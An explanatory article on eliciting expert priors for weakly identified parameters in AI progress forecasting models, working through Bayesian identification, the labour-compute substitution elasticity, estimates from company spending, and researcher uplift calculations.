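# Expert elicitation of priors for weakly identified parameters in AI forecasting models

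## AI forecasting models and the numbers they have to assume

Many forecasts of AI progress come from mathematical models that turn quantities such as computing power and research staff into a date, or a range of dates, for some milestone. The models' equations contain numbers that nobody has measured well. Modellers estimate these numbers by asking experts or using their own judgement, and express each estimate as a range of values with probabilities attached. Expert elicitation is the structured way of doing this, and statisticians developed it long before anyone applied it to AI.

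A case from December 2026 suggests how much can depend on the numbers a forecasting model assumes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just postponed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted the time to improve its security and alignment work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The next day a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, put the delay through its model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too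 low.

The six weeks shrink to three days because staff keep finding better training methods in the meantime, and a run that starts in January uses them. In the same forecasting model, a rule that temporarily keeps new AI models out of research has more effect. If a company waited 14 days before using each new model for research throughout the period of rapid automation, Lifland expects that the median date when AI can fully automate AI research would be about two weeks later, and the median date when it can automate nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's latest model themselves with superintelligence as the endpoint and found that the 14-day wait caused a 37-day delay.

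Results of this kind depend on several assumed numbers: how much AI already speeds up research, how far extra research labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing power, how quickly AI systems get better at choosing experiments, and how fast new improvements get harder to find. If most progress came from the size of training runs, a six-week delay would set progress back by much closer to six weeks.

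### Parameters, priors and posteriors

The fixed numbers in a forecasting model are its *parameters*. Alongside its main model, the AI Futures Project has a very small one with only three parameters. It tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies programmers' output. The parameters are today's uplift, the time the part of the uplift above 1 takes to double, and the uplift at which AI could replace human coders altogether. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's members, put them at 2, five months and 20. With these values, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

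When asked in April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave an average uplift of about 4. An outside study found at most 1.2, which its researchers thought was too low. If the other numbers stay the same, the wait is 13 months starting from an uplift of 4 and 33 months starting from 1.2.

Bayesian statistics combines data about a number like this with the modeller's earlier beliefs about it. The *prior* is a probability distribution for the parameter before these data are taken into account. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data given each possible value of the parameter. The *posterior*, the updated distribution, is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

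Suppose, using invented figures, that the doubling time can only be four months or eight, which puts the end of human coding 17 or 34 months away, and that a forecaster gives each value 50%. A new survey then produces a result that had a 30% chance of occurring if the doubling time is four months and a 10% chance if it is eight. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the posterior is 75% for four months and 25% for eight. A sceptic who began with only 10% on four months gets 0.03 and 0.09, and ends with 25% on four months. A few more surveys as informative as this one would bring their estimates closer together.

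Suppose instead that the two likelihoods had been 21% and 20%. The first forecaster would move from 50% to 51%, and the sceptic would stay at about 10%. It would take more than twenty such surveys to shift their beliefs as much as the one above did. Statisticians call a parameter *weakly identified* when its different values predict almost the same data, so that the data hardly narrow the range of plausible values. The forecast then depends on what the expert believed at the start.

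A full-sized model has too many parameters to solve by hand, so modellers use *Monte Carlo simulation*. The computer draws a value for each parameter from its distribution, runs the equations forward to get a date, and repeats this many times. The spread of dates is the forecast. To estimate a policy's effect, modellers can run each draw with and without the policy and compare each pair of results.

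One more term is needed for data that come in groups. Say five companies have surveyed their programmers about uplift, and one of them asked only a dozen people. Treating that company alone throws away what the other four reveal, and lumping all five together ignores real differences between them. In a *hierarchical model* each company's uplift comes from a shared distribution, and the modeller estimates the centre and the width of that distribution along with everything else. The company with a dozen answers then borrows from the rest. (With only five companies the width is itself hard to estimate, and it needs a prior too.)

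### The AI Futures Model

The forecasting model behind the training-delay estimate is built around a loop and comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the group has revised several times since.

The central quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so better algorithms raise it just as more chips do. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks, and a company can set up experiments faster. But experiments also need chips to run on, and faster coding doesn't increase the supply of chips. *Experiment throughput*, the rate at which the company gets experiments done, therefore depends on both coding labour and computing power. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other, is one of the numbers the modellers have to supply.

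Throughput measures only the quantity of experiments. *Research taste* is skill at choosing and interpreting them, and the model measures it as value gained per experiment. Research effort is taste times throughput. It raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the loop repeats. But ideas get harder to find, so each further gain in efficiency requires more research effort than the last.

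The AI Futures Project examines whether the feedback loop in AI research speeds up or slows down. It considers a restricted case in which AI has fully automated the research and only its research taste improves from then on, with no extra chips and no further gains in coding. With Eli Lifland's median parameter values, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before, so the process slows. In 38% of the simulations, though, each doubling takes less time than the last. Which of these happens depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

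The modellers say that data support only some of their parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Past growth in computing power is among the better-supported values, and so, more or less, is the trend in *time horizon*, a measure from the testing organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. But the 2025 version also needed a value for the time horizon at which an AI system could replace a company's whole coding staff, and Kokotajlo wondered whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. The shape of the trend was also uncertain. Kokotajlo preferred faster-than-exponential growth; switching to a plain exponential, with everything else the same, moved the forecast for full automation of coding five years later, to 2034. In 2026 the group shifted most of its weight from time horizon to coding uplift, largely because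 it is less unclear what level of uplift would count as full automation. Other inputs stayed about as uncertain as before. For example, the modellers' own 90% range for how much research would speed up with unlimited coding labour ran from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

Forecasts also depend on a model's equations and code. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the date for a superhuman coder moved back by about five years at median settings. The group attributes roughly one of those years to new parameter estimates, another to slower projected growth in chips and staff, and the rest to changes in the equations and code. The old model ignored the computing power that experiments need, handled diminishing returns wrongly, and had a bug. A prior expresses uncertainty about a parameter's value, so it can't correct for a term missing from the model.

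In November 2026 the group had to update its forecasts substantially. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive set of parameters.

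They then applied a crude form of Bayes' rule to the old simulations. They discarded every run that did not match the new figure and took the forecast from the remaining runs. The median date for full automation of AI research was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates moved later again, because the runs that fit both figures tend to grow more slowly.

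There are two reasons to be careful with this update. The "data" were partly a judgement, since METR had guessed AI's share of the acceleration. And runs that had less than a 4% chance beforehand come from the edge of the prior, which is probably the part its makers had thought about least. Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered result with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave the second half of 2027 and one mid-2028. They took the surprise as a sign that something in the model was wrong, but could not say with any confidence what.

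### How earlier models set their inputs

Earlier models also relied on guesses, but about different quantities. The first forecasts of this family estimated when computers would match the number of operations per second of a human brain. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much computing power it would take to *train* something like a brain, and how far better algorithms would reduce that amount. Its median forecast was 2050.

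Tom Davidson's takeoff model kept the brain-based requirement and added automation of the research itself. This required a new input for how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks in AI research and development to automating all of them. Nobody had observed full automation, so the size of this gap was a matter of judgement. With Davidson's settings the model gave 2040. With later data on chips and algorithms, which had both improved faster than Davidson expected, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model of similar design from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034 at its median settings. Epoch had also coded Davidson's model, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* let readers enter their own parameter values, though this leaves open which values are most credible.

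Epoch's Direct Approach started from how well AI models predict text rather than from the brain. One input depended on how quickly trained human judges can tell real text from machine-written text, and there was no reliable data on that. Epoch AI held an internal poll and settled on a skewed distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th of 290. It called this perhaps the most subjective parameter of all. The middle 70% of the distribution spans a factor of about thirty.

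### Asking for a date and asking for an input

Researchers can also ask experts for the forecast directly, without using a model. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) did this for the US economy, surveying economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Respondents can draw on everything they know, including factors a modeller would have overlooked, and their forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

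A forecast that consists only of a date is sensitive to how the question is framed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. One would expect the two dates to be closer. The answers also shifted depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year at which a given probability is reached. A date alone can't be used to estimate the effect of a six-week training delay, which requires a model of the steps leading to the milestone.

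When forecasters ask experts for a model's inputs, the model's equations turn the answers into a forecast. Each expert can answer about the part they know, two forecasters can identify which number they disagree about, and new data can update one part of the model without redoing the rest. The drawbacks are that an expert may have to estimate a quantity nobody has ever observed, and has to trust the equations.

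When superforecasters' estimates of some Direct Approach inputs, collected in a forecasting tournament, were put into that model, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) by 2070. Asked directly, the superforecasters had said 3.75%. For the experts in the tournament, the figures were 65% and 16%. The forecasters may have doubted the model's structure, or they may not have worked out what their own beliefs about chips and spending implied. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, and the inputs that the tournament left out may explain part of the gap. The direct answers aren't necessarily better, given how superforecasters did in Todd's scoring.

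In practice modellers combine the routes. Lifland's parameters in December 2025 gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding, which Lifland then moved to mid-2032 by hand, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Modellers can also ask experts for something between a date and an input. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Like a parameter, the answer covers a single step in the forecast, but it concerns events that people could in principle observe.

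## Parameters the data cannot pin down

Some parameters in a forecasting model are uncertain only because few people have measured them. A company that has surveyed a dozen programmers about AI assistance can reduce that uncertainty by surveying a thousand. For a weakly identified parameter, however, more data of the same kind hardly helps, so the forecast still depends on the expert's judgement.

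### What identification means

Statisticians call a parameter *identified* if an analyst with unlimited data could work out its true value, and *non-identified* if several values fit every possible dataset equally well. For example, an analyst who sees only a laboratory's total output can't tell how much of it is due to the researchers and how much to their equipment.

The data can only narrow a *partially identified* parameter to a range. Suppose 80% of a company's staff answer a survey, and half of those who answer report that AI has doubled their output. The share for the whole staff is between 40% and 60%, depending on how the people who did not reply would have answered. The same survey at a larger company would give more precise end points, but the gap between them would remain.

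Enough data could in principle pin down a weakly identified parameter, but the analyst might need thousands of times more observations than anyone will ever collect, so in practice it behaves like a non-identified one.

A wrong model is harder to notice than a weakly identified parameter, which at least produces a wide posterior. If an analyst fits a straight line to points that lie on a curve, each new point narrows the error bars on the slope, even though the true relationship has no single slope. The output contains no sign that the model is wrong.

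In the 1970s the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that identification depends on the likelihood alone, so a prior can't create it. Dale Poirier's *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998) examines what a Bayesian learns from data when identification fails, and Paul Gustafson has since written a book on partially identified models. The central result applies when the parameters are rewritten so that only one part, the identified part, affects the data. The data update that part, but the prior for the rest, given the identified part, passes into the posterior unchanged.

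Suppose a and b are independent unknown numbers, each with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The observations depend only on the sum of a and b, and there are enough of them for the analyst to know that the sum is exactly 2. The same problem can be described using the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, which have independent N(0, 2) priors. The data fix s at 2 but provide no information about d, so its distribution remains N(0, 2). Since a = (s + d)/2, the posterior for a is N(1, 1/2), and more observations will not change it.

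A second analyst sees the same data but starts with a prior mean of 1 for a, so d also has a prior mean of 1. The posterior mean of a is then (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The two analysts' means for a started one unit apart and end half a unit apart. More data of the same kind will not narrow that gap, because p(s, d | data) = p(s | data) × p(d | s), and the last factor comes entirely from the prior.

The variance of a fell from 1 to 1/2 in this example, even though the data fit a = 50 and b = −48 just as well as a = 1 and b = 1. So a posterior narrower than its prior doesn't prove that the data contained evidence about that parameter by itself. Poirier showed that data can shift beliefs even about the unidentified part, if the prior makes it depend on the identified part. If the prior variance of a is 4 and that of b stays at 1, the posterior mean of a becomes 1.6, and the mean of the difference d moves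 from 0 to 1.2. The mean of d moves only because the analyst assumed that a was more likely than b to be far from zero.

This becomes weak identification if we add a very poor instrument that measures d with an error variance of 200. One reading lowers the variance of d from 2 to 1.98, and it takes 100 readings to halve it. One direct reading of a, with an error variance of 1, would cut the variance of a from 1/2 to 1/3. If an instrument that can measure a this way exists, the problem was only a shortage of data.

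### Labour, computing power and σ

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is the standard example of a weakly identified parameter in AI forecasting. Economists usually write it into a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research effort, K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. When σ is 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra computing power. When σ is below 1, the inputs are called *complements*. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

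In 1967 the econometrician Jan Kmenta found an approximation, good when σ is near 1, that makes it easier to see what data can reveal:

ln Y ≈ γ ln K + (1 − γ) ln L + ½ργ(1 − γ)[ln(K/L)]²

The substitution parameter ρ appears only in the last term, where it multiplies the squared logarithm of the ratio of the inputs. If computing power and labour grow at the same rate, that ratio and the last term stay constant, so every value of σ fits the data equally well.

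Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, then computing power grows 10-fold and labour 8-fold. Research effort rises to 8.89 with σ = 0.5 and to 8.97 with σ = 2. An analyst would have to measure research effort to within 1% to tell these apart. If computing power instead stays fixed while labour grows 100-fold, as might happen if AI took over research faster than companies could buy chips, effort roughly doubles with σ = 0.5, rises 10-fold with σ = 1, and rises 30-fold with σ = 2. (Kmenta's approximation breaks down this far out and, at σ = 0.5, wrongly predicts that effort falls.) The forecast therefore depends on the exact formula in a range where nobody has data.

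Computing power at AI companies has grown much faster than staff, so the ratio has changed, but steady growth at two different rates is not much more informative. The logarithm of the ratio then rises in a straight line over time and the square of that logarithm curves upwards, so σ appears only as a slight bend in the trend of research effort. Other things also bend that trend, such as ideas getting harder to find, and the trend itself is difficult to measure. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and suspects that most of the progress may have come from better data rather than new algorithms.

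A dispute from November 2026 has the same structure. The guess that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive. If Anthropic did so in proportion to the productivity gain, AI's share falls below 50%.

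Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Under that formula, a doubled pace is equally consistent with a 3.5-fold rise in labour with R&D compute on its old trend and with a doubling of both. After taking logarithms, this is the a + b = 2 problem again. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity, which Tadepalli hasn't measured either. Tadepalli infers what Anthropic bought from what a sensible company would buy, so the inference is a kind of prior. Outsiders will find it hard to do better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

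### Estimating σ from what companies buy

One can try to estimate σ without measuring research output, which is hard to do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried this using the way AI companies divide their spending between people and chips. They wanted to know whether AI that does AI research could set off a software-only intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve explosively while the stock of chips stays the same.

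In their model, algorithm quality A improves at the rate θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ, where F is the CES function above and θ is a scale factor. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as A rises. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows along with A.

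If σ is above 1, research effort grows in proportion to A, and progress explodes when φ + λ > 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are, and progress explodes only if φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible, since a constant team of humans could then have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. With the invented values φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, progress explodes if σ is 1.1 but not if σ is 1 or 0.9.

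To estimate σ, they assume that each company picks the cheapest mix of research compute and staff for the amount of research it wants. From this it follows that

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

where H is human staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company responds by using 2^σ times as much compute per employee. The slope of a regression line is therefore an estimate of σ, and nobody needs to measure research output.

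This version treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the latest models. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of those models, and such experiments now take more compute than they used to. So Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute and multiplied by a constant. This adds training compute as a control in the regression.

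The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years, 11 of them DeepMind's. The estimate of σ is 2.58 when the input is raw compute and −0.10 when it is frontier experiments. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. Taken at face value, 2.58 means that a software-only explosion is possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, while a value near 0 means that a shortage of experiments would stop it.

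Both answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do when one input can replace the other. Frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but companies shifted their spending towards them too, as buyers do when they can't do without something.

Whitfill and Wu reran both versions in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

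| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local pay levels used to isolate wage changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

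The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. That seems fair for the frontier-experiment version but not quite right for raw compute, where calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that matters for an intelligence explosion. The estimate from 2020 onwards exceeds 1 by less than its standard error.

The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put the ratio of OpenAI's spending on research compute to its spending on training compute at 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They acknowledge that this makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. They also treat the change in σ when training compute is added to the regression as evidence against the raw-compute version, because σ shouldn't change in a correct model.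 But if research compute is always one third of training compute, the same series is on both sides of the equation. The control then contains the same noise as the dependent variable, and adding it would tend to pull σ down even if the raw-compute version were true. The drop from 2.58 to −0.10 is therefore weaker evidence for a compute bottleneck than it appears.

Later figures don't fit the ratio well. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. (Wu is a co-author of both studies.) For OpenAI, that leaves more than nine dollars of other R&D compute for each dollar of final training. Some of the gap must come from differences in definition, because a company can count a large exploratory run as "training".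 If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, σ is not biased, because the regression gives each company its own constant, which absorbs the error. But σ would be biased if the ratio drifted over the decade while compute was getting cheaper, and about a year of data from each of three companies is not enough to tell whether it did.

Training compute is itself an outside estimate. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Whitfill and Wu's data predate those models, but their Anthropic figures for 2022 to 2024 rest on the same kind of outside estimate. Willison (2025) reproduces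 an earlier correction, in which Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If outside estimates have overshot by more each year as companies disclosed less, estimated compute per employee rises too quickly and the raw-compute σ comes out too high.

The headcounts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The cost-minimising assumption is also doubtful for companies that can't always get the chips they want or train new staff as fast as they hire them. Anthropic has begun to release some of the missing information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but a series of such snapshots from several companies would be much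 more useful for estimating σ.

When setting a prior on σ, the gap between the two versions' estimates is a larger source of uncertainty than the standard errors in the table. Averaging the estimates, 2.58 and −0.10, gives 1.24, a value that neither version supports. Assigning a probability to each version, and then a distribution for σ within each, would represent the uncertainty more accurately.

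There is also no neutral prior to use instead. Suppose a modeller assumes only that σ lies between 0.5 and 2. If all values of σ in that range are equally likely, the chance that labour and compute are substitutes is two thirds. If instead all values of ρ in the corresponding range, −1 to 0.5, are equally likely, the chance is one third. If the parameter were well identified, the data would soon make this choice irrelevant.

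### When σ hardly matters

Not knowing a parameter does less harm if the forecast depends only on a combination of parameters that the data determine, such as a + b in the small example. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published an example. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked what this implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's whole output, given that coding is only part of the job.

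Kwa again uses a CES function, but the inputs are code and everything else a researcher produces. Its σ measures how easily code can substitute for the rest of research work. We cannot infer the σ between labour and computing power from an estimate of this one.

Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. Let g be the coding speed-up per hour, M the increase in code output and U the researcher uplift. Assume that AI helps only with code and that researchers always divide their time so as to get the most research done. Then

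U = [βg^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic published M but not g. For any given σ, though, M = 8 determines g, and g determines U. With σ = 2 the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes 8 = g²/U. Together they give g² = 4g + 4, so g is 4.8 and U is 2.91. Kwa's results for other values barely differ:

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
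|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that two effects cancel. If code and other work are complements, researchers move their time away from coding, so producing eight times the code takes an enormous speed-up, but each bit of speed-up is worth less. If they are substitutes, much of the extra code comes from spending more hours on coding, so the speed-up is modest, but each bit is worth more.

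The same figure also limits σ a little. An eightfold rise in code output rules out σ = 0, because output could then at most double. Kwa argues that the hourly speed-up is surely below 23 and that Anthropic's contributors surely spend more than 17% of their time coding, which puts σ above 0.5. This bound rests on judgement about two quantities that Anthropic could measure.

The cancellation is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the sensitivity of U to σ is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, close to the reported eightfold rise. If code output had risen 16-fold, the same equations would give a researcher uplift of 3.2 with σ = 0.5 and 4.9 with σ = 2. At 100-fold, the range would be 3.8 to 26. σ will therefore start to matter again if Anthropic's code output keeps growing. The effect of σ also depends on which quantity the company reports. If it had published an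 eightfold speed-up per hour instead of an eightfold rise in output, researcher uplift could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.5 for σ between 0.5 and 2.

Researcher uplift is well identified only if Kwa's other assumptions hold, and some of them matter far more than σ does. At σ = 1 the uplift is M^β, which is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa chose 50%, roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked, and recommends that a fuller analysis vary it. The estimate therefore still depends on an informal elicitation, but of β rather than σ. Anthropic's staff could at least report their past time use from experience, which they couldn't do for an elasticity.

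The calculation also treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written before 2025. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. Adjusting only for this difference gives a researcher uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, and adjusting for the extra lines per task as well gives 1.8 to 2.1.

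Kwa counters that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so wordier code can't explain most of it. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, is less convinced, and estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. At σ = 1, that makes the researcher uplift about 1.6.

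The assumption that researchers use their time rationally is the hardest to check. Suppose σ is 1, but researchers enjoy coding with AI so much that they now spend 83% of their time on it. Their code output would be up eightfold, as observed, but their other output would have dropped to about a third of its previous level. Their uplift would be √(8 × 0.34), or 1.7. Anthropic's records would be the same if σ were 2 and researchers were perfectly rational, but the uplift would then be 2.9. Even exact data on how people spend their hours couldn't distinguish the two cases. That would require some evidence of what the extra code is worth.

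Kwa estimates a researcher uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. Including help with work other than coding would raise the estimate, but most of the known problems with the code data are reasons to lower it. A range of roughly 1.5 to 3 seems easier to defend than the ±3% that comes from varying σ between 0.5 and 2.

The effect of a rise in one researcher's output on the pace of all AI research again depends on σ between labour and computing power. With Greenblatt's exponents, which assume that σ is 1, a researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had come well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. With the same weights, σ = 0.5 gives 1.55 and σ = 2 gives 1.89. METR estimates that Anthropic's actual pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with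 a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers all three results.

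## Turning a parameter into a question an expert can answer

Experts can usually give a modeller a few hours at most, which isn't enough to go through every parameter in a full-sized forecasting model. That time is best used on parameters that the data can't settle and that noticeably affect the forecast. Some weakly identified parameters hardly affect it. In Kwa's calculation of researcher uplift, for example, the elasticity between code and other work made almost no difference, so there would be little point in asking an expert about it.

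### Finding the parameters that matter

A *sensitivity analysis* varies a model's inputs and records how much the output changes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes one for a much simplified version of the AI Futures Model. METR changed one parameter at a time, drew the others from their priors, and recorded the median year in which AI would do 99% of AI research and development. The median depended most on how quickly further software improvements get harder to find and how slowly AI takes over research tasks as effective compute grows. The other parameters had modest effects.

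In the full AI Futures Model, which parameters matter most depends on the output. The date when AI takes over all coding is very sensitive to how much faster than exponentially time horizons grow, that is, how much easier each doubling is than the one before. Changing this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. For the time from then to superintelligence, the main concern is the slope of AI research taste, meaning how much better AI systems get at choosing experiments as effective compute grows. Several other parameters can stretch that period beyond six and a half years, including how much research would slow down with a tenth of the compute for experiments and how much it would speed up with unlimited coding labour.

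A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) noticed that changing the parameter for time horizon growth also lengthened the takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers then delayed the automation of coding in a different way, by lengthening the doubling time for today's time horizons, and got the same takeoff of four years and two months. The modeller thought the later start explained most of the effect, because computing power grows more slowly by then. An expert on takeoff speeds therefore has little reason to think about time horizons.

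A sensitivity analysis also depends on the priors it is meant to help improve. If a modeller has given a parameter much too narrow a range, the output will barely change across that range, and the parameter will look unimportant. Trying some values outside the prior is an easy precaution.

### Asking about the parameter or about its consequences

In *structural elicitation*, the modeller asks the expert for the value of the parameter, such as σ, and how sure they are of it. In *predictive elicitation*, the modeller asks what the expert expects to observe, then works out which prior would make the model predict it.

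*Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes parameters that have a meaning outside any model, such as the weight of a star, from those that mean something only within a model's equations. The elasticity in the AI Futures Model is of the second kind. The model first raises compute to the power 0.65, because extra compute brings diminishing returns, and takes roughly the square root of coding labour, because a hundred coders working in parallel achieve less than one coder working a hundred times as fast. The model's elasticity, σ, describes substitution between these two transformed quantities. An expert who repeated either of Whitfill and Wu's values for σ would be answering a different question, because one of their versions uses raw compute and staff and the other uses near-frontier experiments.

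Experts find questions about observable outcomes easier to interpret than questions about parameters, but the answers are less informative and often constrain the prior only weakly. Bockting and Bürkner (2025) describe this trade-off in *elicito*, a paper on software for building priors from expert answers. The software accepts answers about parameters, outcomes, or quantities in between, such as the share of the variation in the data that a model explains.

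### When many priors predict the same thing

The conflict is worst for weakly identified parameters. An expert who describes the data they expect reveals almost nothing about such a parameter, however well they know the subject. The prior predictive distribution for the data y is

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

In predictive elicitation, the expert supplies p(y) and the modeller uses it to infer p(θ). If p(y | θ) barely changes with θ, very different priors lead to almost the same p(y). The method therefore fails for the parameters where expert judgement is most needed, at least when it asks about the same kind of data that the model will later use.

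In the earlier example, the data depended only on the sum of two numbers, a and b. An expert might expect the sum to follow N(0, 2). That answer fits independent N(0, 1) priors for a and b, but it fits two other pairs of independent priors equally well: N(0, 1.9) for a with N(0, 0.1) for b, and N(50, 1) for a with N(−50, 1) for b. The expert's answer gives the modeller no basis for choosing among them, yet if the data show that the sum is 2, the posterior mean of a is 1, 1.9 or 51, depending on the choice.

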